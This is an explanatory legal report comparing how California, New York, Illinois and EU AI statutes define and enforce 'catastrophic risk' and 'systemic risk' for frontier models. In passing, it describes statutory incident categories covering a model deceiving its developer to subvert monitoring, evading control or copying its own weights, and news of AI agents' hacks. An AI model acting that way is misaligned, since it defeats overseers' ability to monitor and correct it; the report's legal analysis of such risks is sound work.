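# The legal force of "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk" in AI statutes

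## The statutes and what legal force means

"Catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk" are legal terms for the danger that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model will do harm on a very large scale. The European Union used "systemic risk" in its AI Act of 2024. California, New York and Illinois used "catastrophic risk" in laws that their governors signed between September 2025 and July 2026. All four laws apply to companies that train the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. "Systemic risk" has an older meaning in finance, the risk that trouble at one firm or in one activity threatens the stability of the whole financial system.

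A few weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations into a series of hacks by its AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Such disputes raise the question of whether regulators can act on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk", or whether the terms mostly record what legislators were worried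 about.

### The four laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions on general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. It has a stricter tier for models "with systemic risk". According to Sayssa's *Systemic risk* (2025), a model falls into this tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is the usual measure of the computing used to train a model.) In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended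 the Act to simplify its implementation.

California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is ten times the EU's, although later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

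New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states' final laws use the phrase "catastrophic risk" instead of the "critical harm" of earlier bills. Two differences in coverage remain. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no express geographical limit, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may cover developers based outside California. The RAISE Act also exempts accredited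 universities in New York when they do academic research.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the law's main addition. Otherwise the law follows what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core regulatory template. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. As of early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force, so any record of state enforcement has to come from a statute less than a year old.

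### "Catastrophic risk", element by element

The three states use the same definition, almost to the letter. It has several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". Because it covers risks, a developer can face a catastrophic risk before anything has gone wrong. None of the three laws sets a probability threshold. In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable harm is one that a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate, and a material risk is one serious enough to matter to a decision. A one-in-ten chance of disaster is surely material, but careful people could differ on whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance is material when the disaster would kill thousands.

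The risk must be that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. Because the list includes storage and use, a model that never leaves the company's own servers can pose a catastrophic risk. The developer's activity does not have to be the sole or main cause. If a terrorist group makes a pathogen and a model supplied the expertise for one difficult step, the group is responsible, but the developer's release of the model may still have contributed materially.

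The laws set two alternative thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses and damage above $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together. Property may be tangible or intangible, so it includes things like data and software. The harm must also arise from "a single incident", which the laws do not define.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

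- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This last requirement excludes some risks of large-scale harm. Suppose a criminal directs a frontier model at every step of an attack on a power grid and causes $5 billion of damage. The model did not act without human oversight, it did not evade its user's control, and no listed weapon was involved. On a plain reading, the risk of that attack is not a catastrophic risk, despite the amount of damage, and neither is the risk that a model will give thousands of patients the same bad medical advice.

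There are also three exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the model outputs but that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statutory name for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Risks from lawful activity of the federal government are also excluded, as is harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

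### Trying out the figures

Three hypothetical outcomes show how the casualty and damage figures work. In each case, the model did one of the listed things and no exclusion applies.

In the first case, 40 people die and nobody else is hurt, which is below the threshold of "more than 50" deaths or serious injuries. Another 11 serious injuries would bring the total to 51 and meet the threshold, while another 10 would leave it at 50, one short. But the definition concerns risk, so the actual death toll is not decisive. If the same failure could foreseeably have killed 80 people, and only luck kept the number at 40, the developer was still running a catastrophic risk.

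Whether two incidents that together cause $1.2 billion of property damage meet the definition depends on how the damage is divided between them. If one causes $1.1 billion and the other $100 million, the larger one qualifies by itself, but if they cause $700 million and $500 million, neither passes $1 billion, and the definition has no provision for adding them up. It is harder to decide what counts as one incident. An AI agent that breaks into thirty companies over a weekend through the same software flaw has arguably caused one incident with thirty victims, though a developer's lawyer would call it thirty incidents. If the total damage is large, that choice alone could determine whether the definition is met.

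The last case, a $3 billion fall in a company's share value, clearly does not count, because all three laws provide that loss of value of equity is not damage to or loss of property. Without that clause, the fall might well have counted, since shares are intangible property. The damage that caused the fall could still count. If the share price dropped because an autonomous cyberattack destroyed $1.1 billion worth of the company's data, the data loss could satisfy the definition, but the $3 billion would not be included in the total.

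### Critical safety incidents

The state laws have a second defined term, "critical safety incident", for events that frontier developers must report to the authorities. It has four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), including changing or removing them, if somebody dies or is physically hurt as a result;
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
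- a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if it kills or physically injures someone;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states define the term identically and that three of the four kinds it covers require actual harm. The fourth, deception of the developer, can qualify before anyone is hurt, but it must meet several other conditions.

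Under this definition, the 40 deaths would count as a critical safety incident if they resulted from a loss of control, because a single bodily injury is enough for that kind of incident. Only two of the four kinds, the materialised risk and the deceptive model, depend directly on "catastrophic risk", and both incorporate its whole definition by reference, including its figures and list of conduct.

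California's SB 53 defines both terms twice, once in the Business and Professions Code, where its main provisions are, and once in the Labor Code, where its whistleblower protections are. The Labor Code definitions refer to foundation models in general, not only frontier models. A theft of model weights that causes only property damage is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but not for the purpose of reporting to the state. A court would have to apply each chapter's definition as written, even if the difference is a drafting error.

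### "Systemic risk" in the EU Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk without using numbers. According to the European Commission's online text, *Article 3*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety and security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be capable of spreading "at scale across the value chain", from the company that makes a model through the firms that build products on it to the people who use them.

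The meaning of "systemic risk" depends partly on two neighbouring definitions. "Risk" combines the probability of harm with its severity, so an unlikely but severe harm can count as much as a likely but modest one. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the best models improve, whereas the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion stay fixed until a legislature changes them.

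The EU term is also much broader. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, EU and voluntary frameworks from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the American bills all rely on high casualty or economic thresholds, while the EU also covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. Forty deaths could plainly be a negative effect on public health or safety under Article 3(65), but the requirement of spread might defeat the claim. An accident specific to one installation may not spread, whereas a flaw that a thousand products inherit from one model could qualify before anyone dies. The EU definition has no exclusion for equity that would rule out the fall in share value, but elsewhere in Article 3 "the Union market" means the place where companies supply AI systems and models, not the stock exchange.

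Because the definition is broad, a regulator in Brussels does not have to prove more than 50 casualties, but it also has no figure to cite when a company disputes that an impact is "significant".

### Definitions and operative provisions

A law containing only the definitions above would not require any company to do anything differently. A defined term starts to matter when it is used in an operative provision, which is a clause that commands, forbids or penalises something. In this report, a term has legal force to the extent that someone's duties or liabilities depend on whether it applies.

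SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" in both ways. The act opens with findings, which nobody can violate. One is that "there is concern" that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including from AI-enabled hacking. This finding is looser than the act's definition, which leaves out hacking under close human direction. Later, the act forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and a large frontier developer that violates this prohibition can face a penalty. Between these two categories are clauses under which developers are "encouraged, but not required" to do something. These clauses look like operative provisions but impose no duty.

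No operative provision in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or the Illinois law forbids a developer to create a catastrophic risk. The duties in these laws concern documents, statements, reports and following the developer's own safety framework. An attorney general can sue over what a company published, told the public, failed to report or failed to do under its framework, but none of the three laws gives a power to stop a release because the model is too dangerous.

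Four questions settle how much force a term has in a given provision.

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" to trigger some duties but not others. A company must publish a safety framework if it passes thresholds for computing power and revenue, even if it believes its models pose no catastrophic risk. But it must report a deceptive model only if the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so it can dispute the duty to report by disputing whether the term applies.

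In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York gives its attorney general the same role, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and expressly rules out private lawsuits under it. The Illinois General Assembly also left enforcement to the attorney general and ruled out private suits. In the EU, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. When only one office can enforce a duty, the duty can go unenforced for as long as that office has other priorities.

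California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in the three states apply only to large ones. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must therefore report incidents, but the statute that creates this duty does not penalise it for failing to do so.

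Developers are the first to decide what the statutes' terms mean, since a large frontier developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. An agency may be next. The New York office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the incident reports, has the much smaller power to accept equivalent federal reporting standards in place of the state's own. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it is not required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". If a case goes to judgment, a judge decides what the terms mean.

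Lawyers and policy analysts can weigh these questions very differently, and five views follow from the way they do it:

- "Catastrophic risk" creates enforceable duties, because a large developer that hides, misstates or ignores the risk in the ways the state laws list is liable to a penalty.
- "Systemic risk" binds providers in the EU, because a model's classification brings obligations with it and the Commission can supervise them.
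- Both terms mainly signal concern and set agendas, and their chief effect is on later laws, company habits and public argument.
- Developers decide what the terms mean, because they write the thresholds and hold the evidence, and regulators have little choice but to start from their judgement.
- The terms are too vague to enforce, because a company cannot tell in advance which risks are "material" or "significant", and a court should not penalise it for guessing wrong.

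## The view that "catastrophic risk" creates enforceable duties

The argument that "catastrophic risk" is an enforceable term rests on how rarely the state laws require proof that a model poses such a risk. Most of their duties depend on the size of a company and its models, and the term determines what the company's documents, tests and public statements must cover. An attorney general can win by showing that a document is missing, that the company skipped a test it had promised or that a statement was false. Proving that a model could foreseeably kill more than 50 people would be hard, because the state would need expert evidence about an event that had not happened, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

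### The duties in SB 53

California's SB 53 is the template for the other two state laws. It imposes seven main duties that involve catastrophic risk.

| Duty | Who owes it | What a breach looks like | Must anyone prove that a catastrophic risk exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The company's website has no framework, or the framework leaves out a required topic | No |
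| Follow the framework | Large frontier developers | The company releases a model without a test that its framework promises | No, only what the framework promised and what the company did |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must cover risk assessments | A large developer's report omits the results of its risk assessments | No |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | The company assesses a model that its own staff use and sends no summary | No, only that the company made an assessment |
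| Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | All frontier developers | A month after discovering an incident, the company has not reported it | Sometimes, depending on the kind of incident |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | The company says that it tested a model for help with weapons when it did not | Only if the false statement is about whether the risk exists |
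| Leave whistleblowers free to report | All frontier developers | The company dismisses a safety researcher for warning the attorney general | No, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it |

A framework has to cover ten topics, including the safeguards a company applies when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, its review of those safeguards before a release, its protection of model weights against theft, and its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use. A company that published a long document on bias and copyright but nothing on weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control would be in breach. Its liability would depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk", even if all its models were harmless.

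The act also obliges the company to "implement" and "comply with" its framework. Most of the framework's legal force comes from these words. Before 2026 the large AI companies published similar documents voluntarily, and a company that ignored its own safety policy broke no statute written to enforce such policies. Under SB 53 the same conduct can lead to a penalty. The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

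Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a model, and the report must include basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company can put this information in the system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

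Models that a company uses only internally have no release date to trigger a report, so large developers send Cal OES summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their own. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public, but late amendments replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Cal OES's page for the act, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports.

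The duty to report incidents depends most on the disputed parts of the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a loss of control kills someone, the state can rely on the death as evidence. But if an AI agent tricks its developer and switches off the monitoring, and nobody is hurt, the company could defend not reporting the incident by arguing that the agent was doing routine office work and was not close to causing mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The view that the term creates enforceable duties is weakest here, because the state would have to prove that catastrophic risk had increased.

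Under the ban on false statements, what the state must prove depends on what the company said. To challenge a claim that a model "cannot help anyone build a weapon", the attorney general may have to show that it can. If a company says outside experts tested its model for six weeks when they tested it for two days, the experts' records are enough. The act excuses a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone does not protect an executive whose belief was careless.

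This ban could also discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, argued that a company's safest course is now to avoid the subject. Another replied that a large developer cannot avoid it, since it has to publish its framework and its assessments. That is true of those documents, but companies still have an incentive to say less in interviews and blog posts, which no law requires.

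### How California enforces them

The penalty clause covers a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, or fails to report an incident or comply with its own framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The attorney general has to sue to recover the penalty, and Cal OES cannot fine anyone.

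Suppose that a large developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and not to sell any model that fails until outside experts have reviewed the safeguards. The company then sells a failed model without that review and states in its transparency report that it followed the framework. To prove the breach, the attorney general has to show that the company was large enough to owe the duty, that the framework contained the promise, that the model failed and that no review took place. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone could have died. The statement in the transparency report is a separate violation, so the maximum penalty is $2 million if the court counts the two separately.

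The act does not explain how to count violations. If a company fails to post its framework on its website for a year, that could be one violation or, on a more aggressive theory, a new one every day. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the penalty for one violation would be trivial, but the total for several hundred would be noticeable. The California Legislature directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which may help the state argue for a higher count, but this general instruction does not settle the count in any particular case.

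Getting evidence of a breach is a larger practical problem than defining catastrophic risk, because most breaches of a framework happen inside a company. SB 53 helps a little. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general can also demand evidence. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena served on OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

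### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower provisions are the only part of SB 53 that a private person can enforce. They bind every frontier developer, including the small ones that the penalty clause does not cover. They protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from giving certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, and may not retaliate against them for doing so.

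To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. An employee who had reasonable cause for a warning stays protected even if the danger turns out not to have existed.

Employees who suffer retaliation can go to court. They must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Before the case is decided, a judge can order temporary relief, taking into account whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover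 reasonable attorney's fees.

SB 53 also extended the reach of California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that breaches of a company's framework and false statements about it are now violations of law, so the general law protects an ordinary engineer who reports them. Employees outside the safety roles are not protected when they report a danger that involves no violation. Neither law protects contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities.

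Critics blame late amendments for these limits. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that changes made between 2 and 5 September narrowed the group. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared the protections would be used unfairly and trade secrets would be lost. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". The newspaper found that federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries protect contractors as well as employees, and let them report any safety hazard.

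The criticism is right about who lost protection, but it overstates how late protection starts. Under the act, a covered employee can report a broken promise in the framework, or a false statement about a model's risks, before anyone suffers harm. The San Francisco Public Press incorrectly reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees were protected only after somebody had been hurt. An employee who warns of a catastrophe needs only reasonable cause, although one advocate told the newspaper that the employee must "demonstrably prove" it.

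A more persuasive complaint, made by the Institute for Law & AI, is that employees will struggle to tell whether a new kind of risk could meet the threshold for casualties or damage, and that this doubt will discourage them from speaking. If no law is violated, SB 53 does not protect an employee who foresees a dozen deaths. The institute also found a gap in the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. A covered employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but is protected against retaliation only with reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest hunch and then loses their anonymity may have no claim under the new provisions. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's lawsuit is the main deterrent.

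### What New York and Illinois add

New York first passed a broader law and then rewrote it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul wrote when signing the original bill that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewritten RAISE Act has nearly the same list of duties as SB 53 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). However, California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a vague framework is easier to attack under New York's wording.

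New York also has a regulator, the office in the Department of Financial Services, that can make rules as well as receive reports. When making rules, the office can consider further reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. The act's examples all concern information, not safety standards for models. Courts would have to decide how far the rulemaking power extends and how much weight to give the office's reading of "catastrophic risk".

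From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. After notice and a hearing, the office can itself fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, and does not need the attorney general to sue. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, which cover the same four kinds of failure as in California.

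New York and Illinois have stricter rules on incident reports than California. A developer in either state must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a company with alarming evidence can argue that it is still investigating and has not yet discovered an incident. That argument would fail in New York and Illinois once the evidence supported a reasonable belief. Illinois sends the reports to its attorney general as well as its emergency management agency, so the official who can sue sees them at once. In New York the reports go to the office, which must consider passing them on.

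The Illinois General Assembly went furthest in checking whether developers do what they have promised, by requiring yearly audits. The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and all other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit report must describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

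The audit would give an attorney general who suspects a breach an outsider's account of it, which SB 53 does not provide. A company can also be punished just for failing to have the audit. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and its framework, and has no duty to judge whether the framework is good enough. The law also lets the company redact the copies it gives to officials, so the attorney general's copy could be missing an important passage.

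California still protects whistleblowers more strongly than Illinois does. The Illinois law covers the same group of employees and also lets them report to the state agency. But it lacks California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary orders and attorney's fees, and it rules out private suits for violations, so an employee would probably have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law may still protect more people than SB 53 does, because it covers contractors and significant harm to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

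### The missing duty to reduce a risk

The main objection to this view is that a company can obey SB 53 and leave a catastrophic risk in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued this in a November 2025 paper opposing the use of SB 53 as a model for federal law. The group wrote that even if a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a system already on the market, the act has "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". The company's only duty might be to tell the truth about the risk. The Institute for Law & AI found a similar gap on the government's side, since Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law.

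Defenders of the act can reply that the duty to mitigate comes from the framework. A large developer must describe how it applies mitigations when its assessments reveal a potential for catastrophic risk, and must then do what it described. If the framework promises to withhold a model until certain safeguards are in place, selling the model without them is a punishable violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the act holds companies to their own commitments, but objects that it sets no minimum for them. It says a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant.

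That example probably overstates the gap. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page announcing that the company does nothing contains no protocols, so the attorney general could argue that the company has failed to publish a framework. But the definition sets a very low minimum. A company could promise one quick test and a content filter of its own choosing, and nothing in the act would let the state object that these were inadequate.

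A company can also weaken its promises. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act does not require the justification to be a good one. The better reading is that a later change does not excuse an earlier breach, because the company failed to comply with the framework it had at the time. A company can avoid a breach by changing the framework before it releases the model. The act is less clear about the weeks after a company adopts a looser policy internally but before it replaces the stricter one on its website. If the company tells customers during that time that it follows the published version, it risks a penalty for a false statement.

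The history of these laws makes it hard to read a broader duty into them, because legislators in California and New York considered a duty to limit the danger and left it out of the final laws. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* notes that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited some releases, required audits and created a regulatory board. SB 53 dropped all three. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, New York's original RAISE Act required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The 2026 rewrite repealed that text and has no equivalent.

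Stanford Law School concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". That description omits the duty to comply, which makes a written intention enforceable. The amount of protection still depends on what each developer promises. A developer that promises strict tests takes on more liability than one that promises little, so the act may penalise the more careful company for a lapse that would be lawful at its competitor. Whether a developer followed the framework it wrote can also be a matter of interpretation.

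Even a strict promise has little effect if nobody learns that the company broke it. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and would reach only fairly egregious cases. California legislators removed an audit requirement from the bill before passing it. Illinois addresses the problem directly by requiring audits, but they do not begin until 2028. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law and the public officers law*, a separate bill, would have an outside verifier check each large developer's compliance with its framework.

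The first official figures on how the California law is working will come from two yearly reports, required from 1 January 2027. Cal OES must produce one on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on reports made by covered employees. New York's yearly reports begin in January 2028, and the first from Illinois is due by January 2029. California's reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and may give little detail because so few companies are involved. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large enough to owe the full set of duties. If Cal OES reports no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none occurred or the companies decided that what occurred did not meet the definition.

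## The view that "systemic risk" binds providers in the EU

In California, a company can truthfully disclose a catastrophic risk without reducing it. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of models "with systemic risk" (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission can fine providers that don't. The argument that the term is binding rests on how models are classified. Classification depends largely on computing power and capability, so the Commission does not have to prove first that a particular model is dangerous.

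### From computing power to classification

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk tier, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51*, the Act's classification rule, the European Commission can also place a model in the tier by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities towards the threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 operations on its main training run, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. No single step passes the threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10^25 does. The synthetic-data figure has to include samples that the company generated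 and rejected. Computing used for safety evaluations does not count, because it does not make the model more capable. The guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin of error in the company's estimate.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks start then, so the Commission can be notified before the model has been trained.

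With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception that presents no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold and how it scores on benchmarks, so a provider might have a good case if it trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations when the leading models took fifty times as many. A provider cannot avoid the classification by citing content filters or other safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to manage.

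The provider owes its duties from the time the model first qualifies, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. A provider that does not notify the Commission is in a worse position, because the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider for failing to notify.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, set out in the Act's *Annex XIII* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computing, the model's autonomy and its reach among business users. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and must give new reasons.

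The Commission never has to show in this procedure how a particular model might cause a disaster. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, high-impact capabilities are a sufficient reason to treat a model as presenting systemic risks. The Commission usually needs only a number from the provider's own training records to put a model in the EU's top tier, whereas California might need expert evidence to prove a catastrophic risk.

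The tier covers providers based outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are not exempt from the extra duties. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. The Commission expects few modifications to be that large for now.

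### The four duties

The duties that follow from classification are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision. A provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
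- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Only the second duty requires anyone to decide whether a given risk is systemic. A provider that does no adversarial testing is in breach because of the kind of model it has, even if the tests would have found nothing. The same is true of a provider that leaves its model weights open to theft.

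The duty to report incidents is also broader than the definition of systemic risk. Under the guidelines, reportable incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights outside the company's control. They also include any malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to harms that the Act lists elsewhere, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if the accident that kills 40 people at one installation is not systemic, the provider would still have to report the deaths.

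To penalise a failure to mitigate, the Commission would need to identify the risk that the provider neglected and explain why it met the definition of systemic. The word "possible" makes this easier. A provider that never considered whether its model could attack hospital networks has failed to assess a possible risk, even if the model turns out to be bad at hacking. A provider that considered the risk but chose weak safeguards is harder to pursue, because although the guidelines call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks", neither they nor Article 55 sets a level of risk that is too high.

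Most of the relevant companies rely on the voluntary, Commission-backed Code of Practice, under which they set their own risk limits. A provider that does not sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

### What the Commission can do to a provider

The duties applied for a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce a risk and impose fines. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. No official in California, New York or Illinois has a comparable power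 under those states' frontier AI laws.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. This could improve safeguards faster than a lawsuit would, but outsiders may see little of how the Commission interprets "systemic risk" until a dialogue fails. Older models complicate enforcement further, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models marketed before August 2025 into compliance.

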